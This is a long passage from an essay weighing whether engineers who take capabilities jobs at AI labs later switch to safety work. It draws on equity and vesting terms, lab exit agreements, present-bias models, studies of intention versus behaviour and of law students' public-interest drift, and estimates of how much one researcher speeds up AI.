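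Employees of a private company usually can't sell their shares on the open market, so they wait for a company-run sale, often called a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy shares from staff at a set price. When a company lists on a stock exchange, existing holders usually agree not to sell for a period called a lock-up.

### Leaving after two years

Suppose an engineer joins a lab on a salary of $400,000, with a $2 million share grant that vests evenly over four years. These figures are invented. The engineer plans to leave for a safety nonprofit after two years and expects to give up half the grant, or $1 million.

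Two years later the share price has tripled and the whole grant is worth $6 million. The engineer owns half of it and would forfeit the other $3 million by leaving as planned. If the nonprofit pays $300,000 a year, the forfeited shares are worth ten years of the new salary.

If the lab never made another grant, the unvested sum would shrink to nothing by the fourth anniversary, so waiting would make leaving cheaper. Suppose instead that on the second anniversary, and every year after that, the lab adds a refresher worth $2 million that also vests evenly over four years, and that the share price stays flat from then on.

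| Anniversary | Forfeited with the original grant only | Forfeited the day before a refresher | Forfeited the day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $3.0m | $3.0m | $5.0m |
| Third | $1.5m | $3.0m | $5.0m |
| Fourth | $0 | $2.5m | $4.5m |
| Fifth | $0 | $3.0m | $5.0m |
| Sixth | $0 | $3.0m | $5.0m |

With refresher grants, the cost of leaving never falls below $2.5 million, so an engineer who waits until the original grant runs out will still give up at least that much.

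However, the engineer would be forfeiting pay for work they haven't done yet, and they would keep the $3 million that has vested. If they sold those shares and paid 45% in tax, they would have $1.65 million left, enough to live on $150,000 a year for eleven years without working. The rise in the share price has increased both the pay they would forfeit by leaving and the savings they could live on afterwards.

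The problem is harder for an engineer who plans to give the money away. The unvested $3 million could pay a nonprofit researcher for ten years, so two more years of capabilities work may seem like a good deed. But the same reasoning will apply to the next refresher grant a year later.

### Vesting and share sales since 2024

OpenAI has made it easier for new hires to leave early without forfeiting all their equity. In April 2025 it cut their vesting cliff from twelve months to six, and that December it told staff it was dropping the cliff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had made a similar change that summer. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fear of losing their job before they received any equity.

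Removing the vesting cliff helps someone who quickly finds out that the job is harmful. Without the cliff, Jacob Coxon would have kept about four months' worth of the Anthropic shares he gave up. But people would still lose their unvested shares if they left in the second or third year, which is when most people following the career-capital plan would want to leave.

Company-run sales have become larger. In December 2024, about 400 current and former OpenAI employees could each sell up to $10 million of shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (2024). A second OpenAI sale, in October 2025, came to $6.6 billion and involved more than 600 current and former staff, an average of nearly $11 million each, according to *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026) on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

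Anthropic's 2025 buyback had tighter limits. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, staff needed at least two years' service and could sell at most a fifth of their shares, for no more than $2 million. A service requirement like this works as a second vesting cliff, because someone who leaves after 20 months keeps their vested shares but can't turn them into cash. Both companies let former staff sell, so employees have much less reason to stay for the next sale.

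The buyback valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. In February 2026 the company was planning another employee share sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Growth like that can keep employees from leaving even when they can sell shares, because those who leave early forfeit shares that could be worth more in a year.

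### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the listing price, this was worth close to $250 billion.

The average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). Early hires pull that average up. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of roughly 5,300 employees held more than $10 million, so the typical employee probably had about $10 million. These are outside estimates, and some of the wealth may not have vested.

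Staff can't sell most of their shares yet, either. Huxiu reports that eligible employees could sell at most 10% of their holding on the first day, and that most ordinary staff must sell through plans they set up in advance, with a 60-day wait before the first sale. Staff who set up a plan on listing day could therefore start selling on about 18 January 2027. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the wider schedule from the prospectus. Up to 315 million shares belonging to officers, non-founder directors, and current and former staff and consultants became eligible for sale on the first day. Hundreds of millions more, including some held by other shareholders, become eligible on each of four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and further batches follow over the next year.

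A lock-up is a weaker reason to stay than it appears, because it binds former employees who own shares for exactly as long as current ones. People with unexercised options are the exception, since companies commonly give leavers about 90 days to exercise them before they lapse. At Anthropic's average exercise price, a leaver with options on 100,000 shares would have to pay $291,000, and in the United States could owe tax on a paper gain of about $8 million, perhaps while the shares were still locked. For anyone in that position, it is worth checking the deadline before choosing a leaving date.

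Waiting also carries a risk. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, closed the next day at $88.30 and fell below the $83 listing price within three trading days. Pau points out in *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in the chip company Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had held on. Wealth advisers told reporters that Anthropic staff were very confident in the company but wanted to sell soon.

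Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing. It is too early to know, because the shares have traded for only two weeks and most are still locked. Departures in 2027 will be more informative. If Zeki Data or SignalFire records where people go when they leave, their figures could show whether newly rich researchers move to safety work, retire or start companies.

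OpenAI's staff still depend on company-run sales. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, put that company's listing in 2027.

People who join Anthropic now shouldn't expect gains like those of earlier staff. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion at its listing price, so a grant made at that price would triple in value only if the company came to be worth more than $3 trillion. A new recruit could still earn a great deal, but large grants at a stable price would give them a more predictable financial reason to stay and a smaller chance of suddenly having enough money to leave. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about AI workers who put money before mission, and the company has asked candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026). Candidates know which answer the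 interviewer wants, so the question is a weak way to screen out people motivated mainly by money.

### Lab pay beside safety pay

According to Ryan Kidd's figures, METR and FAR.AI pay salaries that would be comfortable in most professions. Governments pay less than METR. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, and the maximum on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200.

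Losing shares is therefore a bigger obstacle than losing salary. In the invented example, the engineer who moves to the nonprofit gives up $100,000 a year in salary and $1.5 million a year in shares. Nonprofits and governments have no shares to offer, so even generous salaries can't close that gap while a lab's value is rising.

Since labs pay safety staff like everyone else, an engineer who transfers from pretraining to the alignment team presumably keeps the same equity grant and vesting schedule, and loses almost no money by switching. Pay therefore pushes people who do switch towards their own lab's safety team and away from independent evaluators and governments. This matters if the field most needs outside scrutiny, and people who transfer internally still own shares in the company whose safety they are judging.

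### OpenAI's exit agreements

Unvested shares are the normal cost of leaving. Until May 2024 OpenAI also threatened shares that employees had already earned.

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. This equity was then held as units entitling the holder to a share of future profits, and for many people it was worth millions of dollars. Under the exit paperwork, employees had to sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their units.

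Daniel Kokotajlo had left the month before and refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people could be expected to make that choice. Those who signed couldn't explain their silence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a quiet former employee was satisfied with OpenAI or legally barred from speaking out.

Sam Altman said on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He also said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel a departing employee's units or exclude the person from share sales. Exclusion mattered almost as much as cancellation, because units that nobody may sell are worth little. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had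 not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo didn't lose his equity.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements, as one of its co-founders acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company would no longer use them and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

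Departing employees now rely on these promises for much of their protection. In the United States, a company can generally still offer them extra money for their silence, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can now easily threaten to take away what they already own without publicly breaking its promises. Federal securities rules forbid agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the agency to examine OpenAI's agreements on those grounds.

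California added a law specific to AI, in force since January 2026, that forbids large frontier developers to stop certain employees from telling the authorities about a serious danger to public safety. It protects reports to government and to company managers, but not statements to journalists. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining engineer might well fall outside it, although Coxon's case suggests that such engineers also have things to report. All of these rules leave the ordinary duty to protect trade secrets in place.

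### Non-competes and paid notice

A non-compete clause bars someone who leaves a company from working for its rivals for a set period. California courts won't enforce these clauses against ordinary employees, so they rarely affect staff in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Rules vary in other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban almost all non-competes in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the ban, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. Some companies have given them up voluntarily, including Microsoft, which stopped using them for most of its US staff in 2022 even though its home state of Washington allows them for high earners.

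Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete clause. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company used six-month non-competes for some staff working on its Gemini models and twelve-month ones for some senior researchers. Some of these people spent that time on full pay without working, which British employers call garden leave. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director then at Microsoft, wrote that people contacted him every week in despair about their contracts, and he urged others not to sign them.

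These clauses hinder some moves more than others. An engineer leaving DeepMind for a safety nonprofit or a government institute may be free to start at once, depending on the wording, because neither competes with DeepMind. Joining a safety team at OpenAI or Anthropic means joining a competitor, even if the job is entirely alignment research. The clauses can therefore push people towards independent organisations, while share grants can push them the other way.

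For someone who expects transformative AI within five years, a year barred from rival labs is at least a fifth of the time left. A paid year is better than an unpaid one, and the person may be able to write, teach or advise a government if the contract allows it. DeepMind is also part of Alphabet, whose shares trade publicly, so its staff can sell vested shares without waiting for a company-run sale, though unvested shares still give them a reason to stay.

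### Money that makes leaving easier

Shares that discourage people from leaving can also give them enough money to leave. Some early employees of OpenAI and Anthropic took the risks of AI seriously before they joined, and many are now rich enough never to need another salary. They could work unpaid, take a government post or start an organisation without a funder's approval. Coxon hasn't said how much his OpenAI shares helped him leave Anthropic without another job arranged.

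Others may stay and give the money away. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. According to Huxiu, about half the staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches donations of shares. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some employees plan gifts worth millions, though many want to buy a family home or support relatives first. Some of that money will probably reach safety organisations that have always been underfunded.

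If a company matches employees' donations dollar for dollar, but only for vested shares, its most generous employees have the strongest reason to stay. An engineer who leaves and forfeits $3 million in unvested shares costs charity up to $6 million.

Savings from pay and equity support the career-capital argument because they give people the freedom to take badly paid work. But the people who became wealthy this way mostly joined early, at companies that then grew enormously. Nobody could have counted on that growth in 2021, and someone joining in 2027 can count on it even less. There is also no public count of how many newly wealthy staff have left for safety work, which would show whether the money has helped more people leave than it has kept in their jobs.

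The practical advice is to arrange one's finances so that leaving stays possible. Expert 10 thought an individual's contribution to speeding up AI was usually small and easy to outweigh, but still told 80,000 Hours that people in capabilities roles should avoid any financial position that makes it too hard to move to a job more exclusively focused on doing good, and should keep asking whether they could make that move. The organisation's own career review also advises keeping some financial resources outside the company.

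For the engineer in the example, this would mean living within the nonprofit salary, selling vested shares whenever the rules allow, and not buying a house that requires lab pay. Some lab staff may already live this way. A former OpenAI employee told the Wall Street Journal that the luxury colleagues mentioned most after cashing out was an espresso machine, though that is one person's impression.

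Before signing, an applicant can ask how long the vesting cliff lasts, how soon options expire after an employee leaves, whether former staff may join share sales, and whether the contract contains a non-compete or a promise not to criticise the company. An applicant with another offer can sometimes negotiate these terms. Two years after signing, an engineer with $3 million of unvested shares will have much less bargaining power.

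## Why people who plan to switch may stay

An engineer with large savings and no unvested shares may still never leave a capabilities job. Leaving takes months of effort, and the engineer can nearly always put it off until next year. In the meantime they may stop wanting to leave.

### Putting it off

One cause of delay is what economists call present bias, the tendency of people to give extra weight to whatever they would suffer or enjoy now. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate it in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) with a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that in February nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, but that when 1 April arrived, most people would put the work off.

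In their model, a person counts today's costs in full and multiplies every later cost by the same fraction, whether it falls next month or in ten years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving to safety work costs an engineer 10 units, for the applications, the likely rejections and leaving a team they like. Each year of delay costs 4 units, for the safety work they don't do. The engineer multiplies future costs by 0.7.

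Before joining the lab, the engineer compares switching on schedule, a loss of 10, with switching a year late, a loss of 14. Both losses are in the future, so the engineer discounts them to 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.7 × 14 = 9.8, and sincerely plans to leave on time. When the day comes, the loss from switching counts as the full 10, while the loss from waiting a year still counts as 9.8. The engineer therefore waits, fully expecting to switch the next year, but then faces the same comparison. After five years, the engineer has lost 20 units to delay and would still lose the original 10 by switching.

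The outcome depends on whether people know they will face the same temptation again. O'Donoghue and Rabin call those who know this sophisticated, and those who wrongly expect to be more disciplined in future naive. A sophisticated engineer would realise that waiting one year could easily mean waiting two. A two-year delay brings the total cost to 18, which feels like 12.6 today, so leaving now is better. With these numbers, the sophisticated engineer leaves at most a year late, while the naive one never leaves.

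Even a weak bias can put a naive person in this position. If the engineer gave future costs a weight of 0.95, they would still wait every year if a year's delay seemed to cost only 0.5, because 0.95 × 10.5 is slightly less than 10. A year's delay could easily seem to cost that little, since most of the harm from missing safety work falls on other people.

Leaving may also become harder each year, and a naive person can keep putting it off even when they know this. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films get better, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the person gives future costs half their weight. The best plan is to write the report on the first Saturday, but a naive person puts it off three times and misses the best film. A lab career can follow the same pattern if each year brings a more interesting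 project.

Nobody has measured present bias among lab staff, and delaying a switch is sometimes sensible. An engineer who is still learning quickly in their third year may lose little by staying for a fourth. But someone who is naive about their own present bias would give themselves the same reason to stay.

### From intention to action

Psychologists have measured how closely people's intentions match what they later do, though mostly for smaller decisions than a change of career. In 2002, Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) covering 422 studies in total. The average correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, according to *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016). *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports a lower average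 of 0.42 across 465 studies.

If half the people in a group intended to do something and half the group ended up doing it, a correlation of 0.53 would mean that about 77% of those who intended to act did so, along with 23% of those who had not intended to. At 0.42, the shares would be 71% and 29%.

Both figures probably overstate how well an intention to switch predicts switching. People who already exercise tend to intend to exercise and to keep exercising, so part of the correlation comes from habit. When researchers controlled for past behaviour, the average fell to 0.22 across 239 studies. A first move into safety work is a change of behaviour, so the lower figure is the better comparison.

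Correlations also can't show that intentions cause behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. Strengthening intentions did change behaviour, but only by about half as much. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. Sheeran also found that the gap between intentions and behaviour comes mainly from people who intend to act and then don't, rather than from people who act without intending to.

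Many of these studies concern health habits such as exercise and diet, which people can largely control themselves. Switching careers also requires an offer from an employer. It is a bigger decision, though, so people are unlikely to forget about it the way they sometimes forget to take medicine. The first difference makes people less likely to follow through and the second makes them more likely to, so none of the averages can be used as an estimate of *p*, the probability that someone switches in time.

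Intentions tend to predict behaviour better when they stay stable and don't conflict with other goals. Conner and Norman cite a study in which the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions had stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions had fluctuated. In a review of research on physical activity, conflict with other goals weakened the link between intention and behaviour in six of nine tests. A lab job constantly supplies competing goals, such as finishing the next model or sparing colleagues the work a departing engineer would leave behind.

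People also find reasons to do what they want instead of what they think they should. Sheeran and Webb describe research in which this conflict led people to justify giving in. An engineer who enjoys the job can justify staying for one more training run on the grounds that it will teach them something useful for safety, which is probably true.

### Changing one's mind

In the 80,000 Hours collection, Expert 4 describes how a plan to switch could disappear without the person ever deciding to drop it. Someone joins OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build machine-learning skills, makes friends among AI researchers and comes to appreciate what the systems can do. Eventually they accept an argument that people exaggerate the risk from AI, although no argument they heard would have convinced them at the start. Expert 4 says it would not be surprising to hear such a story, but does not present it as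 a case they knew of.

In Expert 1's experience, people at capabilities labs tend to have, or develop, the view that AI alignment will be fairly easy. The expert guessed that much of this comes from motivated reasoning and a wish to fit in with colleagues. Engineers can enjoy the work more if they believe it is safe, which gives them a reason to accept weak arguments that it is. Shaya Zarkesh reported noticing such reasoning only after leaving Anthropic.

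The words "have or develop" cover both selection and changes of mind, though. Pessimists may turn down offers from labs, or resign as Jacob Coxon did, so a lab's staff could become more optimistic without anyone changing their mind. That would not be evidence that a new recruit will become more optimistic, but the recruit would still spend years surrounded mostly by optimists.

Colleagues may also change a recruit's mind with good arguments. Lab researchers see how models respond to training and which safety methods fail, and on some questions they know more than the people who warned the recruit. The recruit may have picked up the original worry partly from friends, perhaps in a university group, and wanting to fit in can make people too worried as well as too relaxed.

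Someone who stays because they have learned the danger is smaller than they thought hasn't made a mistake. They will do no safety work, which lowers *p*, but if they are right, *A*, the harm of the acceleration they cause, is also smaller than they feared. Staying does more harm when an engineer is persuaded by a bad argument.

Expert 4's story suggests asking whether the person would have accepted the argument before they joined. This test would catch many bad changes of mind, but it is too strict, because people who have learned more can rightly accept arguments they once could not follow. A fairer method is to write down, before starting the job, what evidence would make the danger seem smaller, and later check whether that evidence has appeared.

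An engineer can also find a new reason to stay without changing their original beliefs. Expert 1 warns that inertia can keep someone in a comfortable capabilities role, where they are promoted again and again but never get around to the most important safety work. Each promotion gives the engineer more to lose by leaving. It also makes it more plausible that they could do good by influencing the lab from inside, which is a different reason from the career capital they came for. Expert 4 would support taking a capabilities role to influence the lab only if the role were very senior. An engineer who stays for this reason should be able to name decisions at the lab that would have gone differently without them.

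### Law students who meant to help

Nobody has tracked the careers of people who joined AI labs planning to switch, but researchers have tracked law students with comparable plans. Many students enter American law schools hoping to work for poor clients or social causes, then take jobs at private firms. Legal scholars call this public interest drift.

The best figures come from *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues, 1996), which followed law students in the University of Wisconsin class of 1976. In the summer of 1973, before classes began, students answered a questionnaire about the job they would like five years after graduating. In 1985 the researchers asked graduates about their careers, and 86% replied. The analysis counts only jobs in legal aid, as a public defender or at a nonprofit as public-interest work. It leaves out students who weren't white, because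 few of them had answered the earlier questionnaires.

| Job the student wanted before law school | Students | Share whose first job was public-interest work |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of social reform | 60 | 5% |
| Mainly traditional law, some reform | 13 | 15% |
| Mainly reform | 24 | 17% |
| Almost entirely reform | 31 | 26% |

Students who showed early interest were more likely to start in public-interest jobs, but most still started elsewhere. Of the 68 who mentioned reform work at all, 21% took a public-interest job first, compared with 5% of the rest.

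The 117 graduates who started in other kinds of job are more relevant to a planned switch. Two of them were in public-interest work nine years after graduation, but none of the 62 who had started at private firms were. The two who were had both been in the group with the strongest interest in such work in 1973. About 23 people in that group had started outside public-interest work, so roughly 9% of them had moved into it by 1985.

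The questionnaire didn't ask students whether they planned to begin elsewhere and move later, so the 9% doesn't show what share of people with that plan carry it out. Some of the students may have given up on public-interest work before they graduated. The survey also recorded jobs at only two points, so it would have missed a graduate who moved into public-interest work and out again in between.

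Most graduates who started in public-interest work didn't stay long either. By 1985, 14 of the 17 had left for another kind of job. This matters for *D*, the value of the direct route, because a person who goes straight into safety work may not stay in it. But those 14 had at least done some public-interest work, which most of their classmates with similar ideals never did.

The students may not have lost their ideals. *Socialization Effects of Professional School* (Erlanger and Klegon, 1978) had already compared the same class's attitudes before and during law school. It found much smaller changes than critics of legal education had suggested, and proposed studying the job market as well. Public-interest jobs were limited. Safety jobs are also hard to get, so some risk-aware engineers will stay at labs because nobody offers them one.

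The students in *From Idealists to Hired Guns?* (Bliss, 2018) had a plan much closer to the career-capital one. Bliss conducted 153 interviews with students from three cohorts at one elite law school between 2008 and 2014. Of the 37 students in the sample who began with a preference for public-interest work, 18 had accepted internships at large firms by their second year. Nearly all of them said the firm job would be temporary and hoped to return to public-interest work after a few years of paying off debt. No student in the sample moved in the opposite direction.

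The sample is too small, and the school too unusual, for 18 out of 37 to serve as a general rate. But the interviews show how the change happened. The students' commitment to public-interest work had been sincere but vague from the start, and many had exaggerated it to their friends. They applied to the firms tentatively, to avoid risk, rather than because they had become enthusiastic about corporate law during their first year.

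When law students had to tell recruiters why they wanted the job, they rewrote the story of why they had come to law school, repeated it in interview after interview, and worried that it was becoming true. One student, who had claimed an interest in litigation because firms wanted to hear it, "started to believe it". Someone who plans to work in pretraining for three years and then leave would have to tell a similar story, because few labs would hire a person who called scaling dangerous and said they were there to learn.

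Luck also played a part. Three students who had accepted offers from firms went into public-interest work after all, because the firms postponed or withdrew the offers.

The comparison with AI is loose. An engineer can often move to a safety team without leaving the company, whereas a corporate lawyer who wants to do legal aid full time usually has to find another employer. A person who thinks AI might kill everyone also has a stronger reason to act than most students with a general wish to do good. But an engineer who expects transformative AI within five years cannot take ten years to switch, as the law students could.

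### Staying involved in effective altruism

Effective altruists have tried to estimate how long people stay committed to their movement, using weaker data. In 2018 Joey Savoie judged that, of a few dozen people who had been active about five years earlier, roughly half had drifted away, and that the more committed were more likely to have stayed. In 2019 Peter Wildeford used the movement's own survey to estimate that about 60% of people who get involved stay for at least four or five years.

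If people left at a steady rate, 60% remaining after five years would mean about 74% remaining after three years, the time many people plan to spend at a lab. Both estimates are imprecise, because Savoie used a small sample and relied on personal knowledge, and in a survey of members it is hard to distinguish people who have left from people who didn't answer.

Staying involved in effective altruism is also much easier than changing jobs. An engineer can go to conferences, donate and answer the survey every year while still working on pretraining. Others may lose interest in effective altruism but move to a safety team anyway. The estimates are therefore a rough guide to how fast commitment fades. Someone who stays committed still has to act on it and get a job offer. If the chances of staying committed, acting on it and getting an offer were, for illustration, 74%, 60% and 60%, *p* would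 be about 27%.

### Exit dates and if-then plans

The simplest safeguard is to choose a leaving date in advance, but a date alone does not change the sums for the engineer who keeps waiting. On the chosen day, leaving still feels like a loss of 10 and waiting like a loss of 9.8. The date helps if missing it brings an immediate penalty, such as money the engineer has promised to pay a friend for each month of delay. In the example, a penalty of 0.3 would be enough, because waiting would then feel like a loss of 10.1. If promotions had doubled the loss from switching to 20, waiting would feel like a loss of 16.8, and the penalty would have to be more than 3.2.

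The people who most need a penalty are the least likely to arrange one. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, naive people never commit themselves in advance, because they expect to do the right thing without help. Career advisers could address this by suggesting a penalty to everyone who takes a capabilities job planning to leave, not only to those who doubt they will.

People who expect to procrastinate can overcorrect by acting too early. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a student who would write the best paper on Saturday but writes it on Friday night, knowing they would otherwise put it off until Sunday. Similarly, an engineer who expects to keep putting off leaving a lab might quit after a year, before learning much of what they went there to learn. Someone who expects to leave that early has a good reason not to take the job.

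If-then plans are a simpler tool. An ordinary intention might be "I intend to move to safety work in 2029". An if-then plan ties a specific action to a specific cue, such as "If it is the first Monday of March 2029, then I will apply to METR and ask my manager about the alignment team". The person no longer has to notice a good moment or decide what to do when it comes. *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests of such plans and found that they improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect.

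The evidence comes mainly from goals that people could reach by their own efforts in much less than three years. People must also still have the plan in place when its cue arrives, and it won't help someone who has stopped believing in the goal. It should still help an engineer who wants to leave but never gets round to applying. The cue should come well before the intended leaving date, because one professional trying to enter the field went through an eight-month hiring process.

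Telling other people about the plan could help or harm. Sheeran and Webb report that people are less likely to act on an intention tied to the kind of person they want to be once others have noticed it, because they already feel like that kind of person. An engineer whose friends admire them for joining a lab for the sake of safety may feel like a safety researcher without doing any safety research. A friend who asks every six months which applications the engineer has sent may help more than a public announcement. Tracking progress makes people more likely to reach their goals, but they often avoid it when they suspect the results will be unflattering.

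### Written conditions, outside friends and alternating jobs

Some people write down the conditions under which they would leave, so that they can't lower their standards as the lab's conduct gets worse. The conditions need to be specific. "If the company releases a model after its own tests show a danger it had promised to fix first" is much harder to reinterpret than "if the company stops taking safety seriously." Conditions the public can observe are even better, because confidentiality rules may prevent an employee from telling a friend whether a secret condition has been met.

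Such conditions are more useful to someone who took the job because they trusted the company. The career-capital plan requires people to leave even if the lab behaves well, so it also needs a departure date. The most useful condition may be one based on the engineer's own progress, such as being able to run a large experiment without help, because they took the job to build that kind of skill.

Expert 4 would generally support taking a capabilities role to build skills only if the person kept friends who worry about AI risk and kept reading new research on it. The Wisconsin study offers weak support for this advice. Among students with an early interest in reform, 39% of those who joined a social-action programme at law school took a public-interest job as their first job, compared with 16% of those who did not. But only 13 students had joined one, the difference was not statistically significant,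 and the most committed students were probably the most likely to join.

Bliss's interviews suggest one way this safeguard could fail. Students who wanted to do public-interest work formed close groups and scorned classmates bound for corporate firms. Many hid their doubts from these friends and then applied to the firms. An engineer whose friends would treat any doubt about AI risk as a betrayal will learn to keep quiet, and the friends will have no chance to challenge a bad argument. Friends who can calmly discuss the case for staying are more likely to hear it in time to respond.

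Expert 1 was most enthusiastic about researchers who spend some of their time at labs and some outside, at a safety nonprofit, in a safety-focused academic group or working independently, because each environment offers a perspective the other lacks. Expert 1 was thinking of alignment researchers, who can continue much the same research in both places. A pretraining engineer would have to find a new kind of job and face the difficulties of switching again with each move. There is also little time to alternate if transformative AI arrives within five years.

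An engineer could get part of the benefit by doing some safety work before starting at the lab. A ten-week fellowship would give them a reference, friends in the field, and some experience of the work, so they would know what they are planning to return to. Some people who try this will get a safety job straight away and won't need the capabilities job.

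## Weighing later safety work against earlier acceleration

An engineer who leaves a lab for safety work on schedule may still have been wrong to take the lab job. The lab work may have done more harm than the safety work can repair, or very powerful AI may arrive before the engineer has had much time to use what they learned. The fourth and fifth premises of the career-capital argument cover these two risks. It makes sense to test them together, because the sooner such AI arrives, the less time the engineer has to make up for the harm.

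### How much one person speeds up AI

Expert 8 roughly estimated for 80,000 Hours that one more person adds 1/6,000 to the field, because about 6,000 people were authors at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine-learning meeting. Expert 8 thought the benefits to safety were likely to be much larger, though not for big actors such as labs or funders.

A share of 1/6,000 is small, but so is one person's share of all safety work, so comparing them requires a common unit. If AI progress is proportional to the number of researchers, one extra researcher brings very powerful AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half, for each year they work. Everyone working on safety loses that time. One researcher counted about 1,100 people in the safety field in 2025, which makes the total loss about 0.18 of a person's working year. On these assumptions, a year of capabilities work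 cancels roughly two months of one person's safety work.

The result depends heavily on who counts as contributing to AI progress. NeurIPS authors include many academics whose papers have no effect on frontier models. Zeki Data tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways.

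| People who share in the progress | Time one person saves per year of work | Safety work lost, in person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20,900 | 25 minutes | 0.05 |
| 6,000 | 1.5 hours | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 1.1 |

All three rows probably overstate the effect of an average researcher, because extra researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. One forum commenter guessed that losing a fifth of capabilities researchers would slow progress by 5–10%. If so, each person has a quarter to a half of the effect in the table.

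Other considerations raise the estimate. 80,000 Hours notes that progress at one company can speed up others by leaking or by encouraging them to race, although companies also compete for the same chips, staff and investment. Expert 6 adds that an impressive result can persuade others to spend more on training large models. The lost time also comes at the end of the period available for safety work, when the field will probably be larger and able to study more advanced systems.

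Averages also hide large differences between people. Expert 9 thought that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large part of total progress, so a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, by slowing capabilities progress and by doing safety work in the time gained. This holds if a year of that person's capabilities work does as much harm as a year of their safety work does good. If it does a tenth as much harm, choosing safety has 1.1 times the impact of the safety work alone.

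Expert 11 considered a rarer case, a researcher whose exceptional insight would bring AGI forward by six months. If, for illustration, one researcher in a thousand had such an insight, the average acceleration would be more than four hours per researcher, even if the other 999 had no effect. Expert 11 thought that a researcher could choose not to reveal such an idea to their employer. But someone who wants a good reference from a pretraining team would find it hard to keep their best idea to themselves.

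Expert 1 thought a junior person's learning probably outweighs their harm, but would reconsider if a month of capabilities progress did much more harm than a month of alignment progress did good. The experts therefore disagree more about how harmful the lost time is than about one person's share of the work.

### When acceleration might do no harm

Publishing a result earlier makes little difference if other researchers would soon have published it anyway, or if the method works only on today's hardware. Expert 6 also considered most academic machine learning too far from the main bottlenecks to matter, and told students not to worry about it. A student can therefore learn a lot about capabilities research at a university while doing almost no harm. But Expert 6 thought published work that makes training large models more efficient, which is close to what a pretraining team does, was probably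 harmful overall, though not obviously so.

A bolder claim is that faster progress now can make the world safer later. If research slows while factories keep producing chips, a later breakthrough could run on a huge stock of unused computing power, and AI could improve very suddenly. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility, called a hardware overhang, seriously. Expert 6 described a similar overhang in spending. If companies spend more on training now, they have less room to increase spending quickly later, which could give the world more time with systems just short of AGI.

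The overhang argument is weaker if the supply of chips depends on progress in AI. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, co-founder Benjamin Todd described how better models bring in more revenue, which companies spend on chips that are then used to produce better models. If so, slower research would also mean fewer chips. OpenAI has used the overhang argument to defend developing AI quickly, but 80,000 Hours points out that Sam Altman was at the same time pursuing large ventures to expand the supply of computing power.

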